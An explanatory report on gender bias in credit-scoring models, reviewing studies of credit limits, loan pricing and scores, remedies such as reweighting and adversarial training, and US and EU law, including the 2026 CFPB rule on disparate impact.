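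A much larger study of credit limits found a far smaller gap than the one in the entrepreneur's complaint. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021), in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, examined about one million Americans who had taken out a mortgage without a co-borrower. In the study's latest version, men's total credit card limits were on average $1,312 (about 4.5%) higher than women's, after adjustment for factors including location, credit score and the income on their mortgage application.

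Men's higher average credit limit came mostly from people with very high limits. At the median and below, women's limits were roughly $100 to $300 higher than men's.

Blascak and Tranfaglia also found that differences in characteristics, such as men's and women's credit scores, explained 10% of the average gap. Another 87% arose because the same characteristics went with different credit limits for men and women. That part could reflect discrimination, but it could also reflect missing data, since the researchers didn't know people's current income or employment. In counties with mass layoffs, which tend to put more men than women out of work, the gap fell to $278 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that employment and income explain part of the gap.

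A person's total limit also depends on how many cards they apply for, so Blascak and Tranfaglia looked at mailed credit card advertisements to see what lenders were offering. Women received slightly fewer offers than men, but the advertised limits were higher. The researchers think unequal treatment by lenders is unlikely to explain the gap, because card companies now automate most of these decisions. Automation limits the influence of prejudiced employees, but a model can still overestimate women's risk. The study also leaves out anyone without a mortgage of their own, including the spouses whose credit files were thin because only their partner's name was on the loan.

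### Whether scores and prices match women's risk

Coots and colleagues tested for this kind of error by measuring how much profit a lender made from men and from women. If the lender prices loans accurately, a lower-risk group should pay lower rates, and the lender should earn about the same from each group. If the lender earns more from women, it is probably charging them too much for their risk.

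They measured profit as the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate r that makes a borrower's payments worth exactly the amount lent:

amount lent = sum of (payment in year t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100 at 20% interest, and 5% of women and 8% of men default and pay nothing. The lender collects an average of $114 from each woman and $110.40 from each man, so it earns 14% on loans to women and 10.4% on loans to men. It could charge women 16.2% and still earn as much from them as from men.

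The audit covered 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online lender made in 2019.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual percentage rate | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Defaulted | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Lender's annual return | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same average rate, and the lender earned 0.8 percentage points a year more on loans to women. On a typical loan of about $9,400, a rate 0.8 points higher would cost a borrower roughly an extra $140 over three years.

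Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for why women's loans were more profitable, and neither fully accounted for the difference. The first was caution. The lender did demand higher returns from riskier borrowers, but men were the riskier group, so this should have made men's loans more profitable. The second was that women might have been more willing to accept expensive offers. The researchers estimated the lender's returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they asked for, and women's loans were still more profitable.

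The most likely cause is therefore an error in the risk estimates. The lender withheld its own risk score, but the gender-blind model that Coots and colleagues built from the same inputs slightly overestimated women's risk. Women also defaulted slightly less often than men who paid the same interest rate, as one would expect if the lender's score also overestimated women's risk.

The researchers estimated that a model that used gender as an input would raise women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points and lower men's by 0.5. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, while women's would stay about the same, so women would gain mainly through access to loans.

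*How AI Fails Women* (2026), an advocacy report from the Gender Equity Policy Institute, describes a major American fintech lender that profited by overpricing women's loans. This seems to refer to the same audit. If so, the loans were overpriced only relative to the women's risk, because women did not pay higher rates than men on average.

The profit test would miss a lender that refused loans to creditworthy women but charged its female borrowers fairly. The audit also covers only one lender, which estimated gender from first names and could not do so for 17% of borrowers.

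Another American study found a similar error in credit scores themselves. *Are credit scores gender-neutral?*, by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang, studied subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. Women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's after the researchers adjusted for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other measures of risk, according to Bennett's (2025) article for their university, *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*. The study appears to be the one that Navya and colleagues cite as "Liu et al. (2025)" for the claim that women get lower scores than men "despite identical risk profiles".

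The difference of 6 to 8 points alone doesn't prove that the scores were unfair, because the adjustment may have left out something that affects risk. For the same reason, "identical risk profiles" is too strong a description of the comparison. Default rates are better evidence. Women generally defaulted as often as men with the same score, or less often, and if women with a given score default less, the score is too low for them. The study therefore supports the claim that scores overstated women's risk.

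The scores were also slightly worse at separating women who would default from those who would repay, as measured by AUC. This fits Lee and Yang's argument that thin credit histories make women's scores less reliable. The study did not cover borrowers with stronger credit records, so these problems may not extend to them.

A gap of 6 to 8 points is small on the usual 300-to-850 scale. Liu argues that it can still lead to higher interest rates, lower credit limits and more refusals, and that the cost can build up over several loans. The gap would matter most to women whose scores fall just below a lender's cut-off.

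### Leaving gender out when women repay better

If women repay better than men who look the same on paper, a model that doesn't know their gender will overestimate their risk. Suppose that men with no work experience have a 20% risk of default and women with none have a 16% risk, and that each year of experience lowers both by one percentage point. For people with x years of experience, the best gender-blind estimate is

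predicted risk = 20% − x% − 4% × w

where w is again the chance that an applicant is a woman, given the model's inputs. If a third of the people with six years' experience are women, the model gives all of them a risk of 12.7%. The men's true risk is 14% and the women's is 10%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 12% will refuse these women, although it would approve them if it knew their risk.

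Proxies for gender would help women in this example. If other inputs made it almost certain that an applicant was a woman, w would be close to 1, and her predicted risk would fall to about 10%. Such proxies can lead a résumé screener to copy prejudice, but they can make a credit model more accurate for women because it is trained on a different label.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured this effect in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from a fintech company. They trained credit models with and without gender and simulated the lender's decisions under different legal rules. In one simulation, letting the models use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to *AI Bias*, an article from Smith School of Business, which is part of two of the researchers'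 university. Leaving gender out also slightly reduced the lender's profits, because the lender turned away women who would have repaid.

According to the article, women tended to be more creditworthy than men, other things being equal, but men often had stronger records on other factors the models used, such as work experience. Men were also the majority of borrowers, so the models mainly learned patterns that fitted men. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones and were also more accurate and more profitable.

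The 30% to 50% figure is a cut in rejections, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.5-point rise in women's approval rate that Coots and colleagues estimated. If a lender rejected only 5% of women, cutting those rejections by 30% to 50% would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The simulation used data on people who had received loans, so selective labels could affect the result.

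Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, analysed car loans from a European bank and found that banning gender from credit scoring does not necessarily benefit women. Andreeva told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2019) that equal treatment did not automatically lead to equal outcomes because the models' remaining inputs were still correlated with gender.

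Removing gender from a model can also help women where they default more often than men, as they did in the German data that Hurlin and colleagues used. So a lender can't predict whom a gender-blind model will favour without knowing how men and women with similar files repay.

### A Finnish lender that used gender openly

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. He had lost points in his credit score for being male. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he had no missed payments on record and that the lender did not ask about his income.

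The lender used a score that another company had calculated from population statistics. The scoring system gave people fewer points if bad credit records were more common among people of their gender, age, first language and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women because they defaulted more often, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

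Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018 that this was discrimination. It banned the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable if the lender continued. The company said it would appeal but never did.

Kirsi Pimiä, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, called the ruling the first legal decision about discrimination in automated lending. In a statement published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, Pimiä said that other lenders appeared to use similar scores. Finland's data protection authority separately ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it assessed creditworthiness, after finding that it had used an upper age limit and ignored an applicant's finances, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

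The case is unusually clear evidence that the lender relied on gender, because the same application from a woman would have succeeded. It doesn't show that the score was wrong about men's average risk. The tribunal objected that the lender had judged one man by other people's behaviour. Svea Ekonomi's score used gender in place of detailed information about each borrower, while the models tested by Kelley and Coots and their colleagues used both, so the case provides little evidence about how accurate a fuller model would be.

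## Corrections for gender bias and which of them a lender may use

Svea Ekonomi broke Finnish law by using gender in its score, yet Kelley and Coots and their colleagues found that women did better when credit models included applicants' gender. A lender that wants to correct its errors about women therefore has to check how much accuracy each remedy would lose and whether the law allows it. Most of the remedies come from research on hiring and medicine, where the errors often have different causes than in credit scoring.

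### Removing names, gendered words and other proxies

Deleting clues to gender is the simplest remedy. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this to biographies, the gaps between men and women narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy, but many weak proxies for gender remained.

Credit models rarely use names or free text, so a lender that already leaves out gender would have to delete financial columns next. The loss of accuracy depends on how well each column predicts default. In one of Hurlin and colleagues' decision trees, neutralising the telephone column made the gap in approval rates insignificant and lowered the AUC by only 0.006. Deleting repayment history would reduce accuracy much more, because it is usually one of the best predictors of default.

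A lender could instead keep a column, such as income, and subtract from each value the average for the applicant's gender. In the loan applications that Hassani studied, men's average monthly income was $5,770 and women's was $4,530. Afterwards, a man and a woman who both earn $5,000 would have values of −$770 and +$470. The averages for men and women would be equal, but the model would treat the woman as better off than the man. If income affects repayment in the same way for both, the correction adds an error. The lender would also need to know every applicant's gender to make this correction.

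### Rebalancing and reweighting the training data

Rebalancing means changing the number of men's and women's records in the training data. It works best when the data include too few women. Larrazabal and colleagues' X-ray networks did about as well for each sex when trained on a balanced set as when trained only on that sex. Adding synthetic records of women gave mixed results in Straw and Wu's liver models.

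Some evidence also comes from lending. Kelley and colleagues rebalanced their fintech data by either removing men's records or adding women's. Both methods reduced discrimination against women, with varying losses of accuracy and profit.

Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count for more. A common version chooses the weights so that gender and the label are unrelated in the training data. For a person of gender g with label y, the weight is

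weight = Pr(g) × Pr(y) / Pr(g and y)

The table applies this formula to the earlier examples of the employer whose managers preferred men and the lender whose female applicants were more likely to repay.

| | Hiring | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the favourable label | 50% hired | 80% repaid |
| Women with the favourable label | 30% hired | 88% repaid |
| Weight for a woman with the favourable label | 1.53 | 0.95 |
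| Weight for a woman with the unfavourable label | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Favourable rate for both after weighting | 46% | 84% |

The weights offset the managers' prejudice in the hiring data, but in the credit data they remove a real difference in default rates between men and women. A model trained on the weighted credit records would overestimate how often women default, so a lender should check which group's risk the model gets wrong before reweighting repayment data.

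The clearest figures on what a lender loses by reweighting a credit model concern a disadvantaged group that shared an ethnic and socioeconomic background, not a gender. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months. The models did not use ethnic or socioeconomic background, but a logistic regression still approved the group at 0.67 times the rate for everyone else. Among people who repaid, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

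Reweighting raised the ratio of approval rates to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, a small loss for such a large change in approvals. But a higher ratio doesn't prove that the lender would refuse fewer people who would repay, since the ratio can also rise when a lender approves more people who go on to default.

The result may not apply to gender. Men's and women's approval rates were close to equal in the Taiwanese data, so a gender correction would need to change less and would probably cost less.

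### Changing the label or filling in missing outcomes

If a label is wrong, replacing it deals with the cause of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the healthcare model's manufacturer to develop a new target, which reduced their measure of racial bias by 84%. Li and colleagues similarly stopped counting applicants as failures when the employer had never interviewed them, and employers can do the same.

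A credit model that predicts default already has a fairly direct label, so the bigger problem is selective labels, meaning that the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. It can fill this gap by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Take the earlier lender that had approved 500 men with short credit histories, 400 of whom repaid, and refused 500 women with short histories, 460 of whom would have repaid. Suppose it had lent to 100 of the people it refused, chosen at random. On average, 92 would have repaid. If the lender simply added them to its records, the repayment rate for short histories would be 492 out of 600, or 82%, still below its cut-off of 85%. But those 100 people stand for 500, so each should count five times:

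(400 + 5 × 92) / (500 + 5 × 100) = 86%

The lender would approve people with short histories, including the 460 reliable women it would otherwise turn away. It would not need to know anyone's gender, because the weight depends only on the applicant's chance of being in the sample.

The cost of the experiment depends on the interest rate. If the lender makes $100,000 of one-year loans, each for $1,000, and defaulters pay nothing, it would collect $110,400 at 20% interest but only $96,600 at 5%. The sample is also so small that in roughly one experiment in six, enough borrowers would default by chance to leave the estimate below 85%.

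The Asian platform that Hu and colleagues studied went further and lent to every applicant for a month. A lender that makes large loans could not afford that, but it could lend to a sample of the applicants who scored just below its cut-off.

### Separate models and cut-offs for men and women

Doctors already use separate cut-offs for women and men for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Healthy women tend to have less of it than healthy men, so a shared cut-off can miss heart damage in women. These cut-offs are fixed rules based on levels in healthy people, not learned by a model.

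Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) reported a trial of this rule in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. Ten hospitals switched at randomly assigned times to a more sensitive test with cut-offs of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Among 48,282 patients, the change increased the number of women found to have heart damage by 42% and the number of men by 6%.

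More diagnoses did not clearly lead to better health. Before the change, 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 17% after it, a difference that chance could explain. Women were still much less likely than men to get treatment. For example, 15% of women and 34% of men with heart damage had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The hospitals changed the test and the cut-offs together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

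In lending, separate cut-offs can equalise the approval rates of creditworthy men and women, but they can be expensive. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* estimated the cost for racial groups, using American credit scores. It compared each policy with the most profitable set of cut-offs, one for each group:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
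| Equal approval rates among people who repay | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among all applicants | 69.8% |

Correcting for gender bias would probably cost less, because men's and women's default rates are often close, as in the American loans that Coots and colleagues audited.

Another method, reject-option adjustment, changes decisions only near the cut-off. The lender approves people from the disadvantaged group who fall just below it and refuses people from the other group who are just above it. This limits the loss of accuracy, since the model's predictions are least certain for these applicants, but two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their gender.

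A lender can also let a single model use gender, as Coots and Kelley and their colleagues did in their simulations. Kelley and colleagues also tried replacing actual gender with an estimate based on the applicant's other data. This substitution reduced discrimination more than rebalancing did, hardly affected accuracy and slightly increased profit.

### Fairness constraints and adversarial training

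A developer can make fairness part of the training itself. One way is to set a limit on the gap between men and women and look for the most accurate model within it. Another is adversarial training, which uses two models. One predicts default, and the other, the adversary, tries to work out each person's gender from the first model's score or internal features. The developer trains the first model to make this quantity as small as possible:

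error in predicting default − λ × adversary's error in predicting gender

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ lets training reduce the first model's accuracy further to make gender harder for the adversary to predict.

If the adversary gets only the scores, the model has to produce the same distribution of scores for men and women. That would make the scores wrong in the credit example, where women's true average chance of repaying is eight points higher. If the adversary also gets the repayment outcomes, the model only has to match the distributions for men and women among repayers and among defaulters. Women's average score can then be higher, although calibration may still suffer.

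Results in medicine are mixed. Methods like these closed some gaps in Yang and colleagues' X-ray models with little loss of AUC, though small gaps often grew at other hospitals. The attempt in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* narrowed one gap and widened another. Karvonen and Marks reduced gaps in hiring decisions by editing the model's representation of gender after training.

At the Southern European lender, adversarial training raised the ratio of approval rates to 0.84. Alcarva reports that it also lowered the AUC by about 2.7 points, from 0.792 for an ordinary neural network to 0.765. The corrected network still ranked applicants better than the logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.734. A lender that moved from logistic regression to the corrected network would gain both accuracy and more equal approvals.

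### Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps

Developers usually train many models and keep the most accurate. Several may be almost equally accurate but approve different people, so a lender can choose the one with the smallest gender gap. In Hurlin and colleagues' decision trees, changing only the range of settings turned an insignificant gap into a significant one. Kelley and colleagues found that considering gender when choosing a model's settings reduced discrimination against women, even though the models did not use gender as an input.

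Choosing a model on accuracy alone could widen the gender gap in approvals. The ordinary neural network at the Southern European lender was more accurate than the logistic regression, but its ratio of approval rates was 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the logistic regression.

A search can also select a model whose gap only looks small by chance. Suppose a lender tests 50 models that all have a true gap of 3 percentage points, and chance typically shifts each measurement by 1.5 points. If those errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about −0.4 points, so the chosen model will seem to have no gap. Testing every model on the same applicants would make the errors correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The lender should measure the chosen model's gap again on new data.

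### Which remedies need to know a person's gender

Whether a lender may use a remedy depends largely on when it needs gender.

| Remedy | To build or check the model | To decide on a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting proxies | Yes, to find them | No |
| Subtracting men's and women's averages | Yes | Yes |
| Rebalancing or reweighting by gender | Yes | No |
| Lending to a random sample of refused applicants | No | No |
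| Separate models or cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training or a fairness constraint | Yes | Usually not |
| Searching among gender-blind models | Yes | No |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars corrections that use an applicant's gender in the lending decision. Approving a woman but refusing a man with the same file would be disparate treatment, even if the lender meant to correct an error. Congress allowed lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system but made no such exception for sex.

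A doctor may use a lower troponin cut-off for women, and many medical risk scores include sex as an input, because the same reading can mean different things in men and women. A credit model can have the same statistical reason to use gender, but the law doesn't accept that reason.

American lenders also have trouble with remedies that need gender only to build or check the model. They must collect applicants' sex for home mortgages but generally may not ask for it on other consumer loans. An exception lets lenders ask, under set conditions, as part of a self-test of their compliance. A 2026 rule change did not change the limits on what lenders may ask, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

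Many lenders and researchers therefore estimate gender from first names. Errors in these estimates make gaps look smaller than they are. If the estimates are right for 95% of people labelled as men and 95% of those labelled as women, the measured gap will be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times the true one, so a 5-point gap will appear as 4.5 points. A lender could still find a large gap this way, but could easily overlook a small one.

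### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Until 2026, American lenders had a strong legal reason to look for fairer models, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included a disparate-impact test. A lender risked failing that test if it ignored an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between men and women.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the Act forbids disparate treatment but not disparate impact.

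The bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The main law on job discrimination bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of sex or race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders only from discriminating "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics, and the bureau argues that this phrase does not refer to consequences.

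The old test came from the Federal Reserve, which relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the regulation in the 1970s. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The bureau replies that such reports can't add what the Act's text leaves out.

The bureau also argues that the old test could defeat the Act's purpose, because lenders worried about unequal results might consider sex or race when writing their policies, or avoid new methods that would expand credit. It adds that the test could burden developers of AI models, and that balancing results between groups may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

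The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Many critics made legal arguments:

- The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact in 1971, three years before Congress passed the Act.
- One section of the Fair Housing Act has no wording about consequences either, and the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact.
- The Act makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional.
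- Courts and federal agencies had accepted the old reading for decades, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

The housing comparison is the hardest for the bureau to answer. The bureau points out that the relevant section of the housing law sits beside an exemption for property appraisers, which would serve no purpose if the law covered only intentional discrimination. It finds no similar exemption in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On damages, the bureau says that intentional violations can differ in degree. It also discounts the earlier court rulings because, by its account, none analysed the Act's text closely. It counts two federal appeals courts that had found that the Act covers disparate impact and two that had assumed so.

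Critics also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau answered that lenders remain liable for proxies they use intentionally, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. One commenter asked the bureau to state explicitly that it could still prohibit intentional proxies. The bureau replied that the new official commentary already made this clear. The commentary covers neutral criteria that act as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics".

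This answer covers a lender that picks a column because it reveals gender. It doesn't cover a model that finds weak proxies by itself, or one that overestimates women's risk because it lacks information about them, both of which can happen without anyone intending it. Under the bureau's reading, the error that Coots and colleagues found would not by itself violate the Act.

The word "advantaging" may also create a risk for lenders that try to correct such errors. If a lender feeds an estimate of gender into its model so that more women qualify, it is using a proxy on purpose. It is less clear whether reweighting and adversarial training carry the same risk, because they use gender in training but not in the decision. A lender would be in a stronger position if it could show that the change made its estimates of credit risk more accurate. Collecting better data on people with thin credit files,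 or lending to a random sample of refused applicants, would be safer still, since neither requires sorting people by gender.

Some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' characteristics to check their own results. The bureau did not ban these checks, but it declined to give that confirmation, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws.

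The Act allows special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders could formerly reserve such a programme for women. The CFPB's web page *12 CFR Part 1002* confirms that, under the rule, they may no longer use sex as the characteristic that participants must share. NCLC notes that the requirements for non-profit programmes have not changed, and a lawyer in American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* says that lenders might work through non-profits instead.

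### Lawsuits and the laws that still apply

Opponents have filed two lawsuits to overturn the rule, one in May 2026 and one in October. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies brought the May case in Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to banks and others, and the software developer SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the bureau did not follow the required procedure. NFHA says the change increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms.

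The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders must follow the new version for now. Under the judge's schedule, the two sides will submit written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the Court may well agree with the bureau.

The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they challenge the same three changes: the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special purpose programmes, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Their statement mentions women but focuses on Black borrowers and other communities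 of colour. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* also describes this as the second suit.

Even if the rule survives, disparate impact will still matter for mortgages. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision applies to the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but NCLC points out that borrowers can still sue under the Act itself.

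For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the answer depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law can cover disparate impact. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen liability for disparate impact, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending.

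States have already applied these laws to automated lending. Massachusetts alleged disparate impact in its 2025 case against the student lender Earnest. *Disparate impact discrimination in AI underwriting alleged against student loan company*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, advises lenders to keep managing disparate impact risk.

New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, adopted in December 2025, could effectively require mortgage lenders to search for fairer models. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the Mortgage Bankers Association's claim that a lender must prove there is no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The association also says challengers can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large. It sued on 3 September 2026, arguing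 that the safest way to comply is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

A national lender therefore still has good reason to test for gender gaps. Another reason, according to American Banker, is that people have five years to bring a claim, so a future administration could examine loans made now.

### What European lenders may do

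European Union Directive 2004/113, which covers the supply of goods and services, prohibits treating someone worse because of sex. It also prohibits neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A credit model that does not use gender could unintentionally break the second rule.

The directive leaves little room for separate models or cut-offs for men and women. It originally let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different prices if reliable statistics supported the difference. The EU's highest court struck down that exception in 2011, with effect from December 2012. So insurers in the EU may not charge women less for car insurance because women as a group have fewer severe accidents. The Finnish tribunal applied a similar principle to credit when it rejected Svea Ekonomi's use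 of men's higher default rate.

The EU's AI Act classes credit-scoring systems as high-risk and adds duties for the people who build and use them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

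A bank that develops a scoring system or substantially changes one will count as its provider and must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and assess whether the system complies. A bank that only uses someone else's system must monitor it and provide human oversight. Retraining a purchased model to reduce a gender gap could therefore make a bank the provider and bring the heavier duties. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

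The amendment also makes it easier to test for some kinds of bias, because a new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions: synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and the organisation must protect the sensitive data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

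A lender generally won't need this permission to test for gender bias. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) takes its definition of sensitive data from the EU's general data protection law, whose list includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. A European lender can therefore record applicants' gender for testing under the ordinary rules on personal data, which still require a lawful reason and limit collection to what is necessary. Article 4a would matter more for a group defined partly by ethnicity, like the one in Alcarva's study.

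European lenders are thus better placed than most American ones to measure their errors about women and look for a model that makes fewer, but they may not have much time. The professional association Isaca warns in IT Finanzmagazin that correcting a biased model takes months, because a bank has to revise the data, retrain the model and change its procedures.
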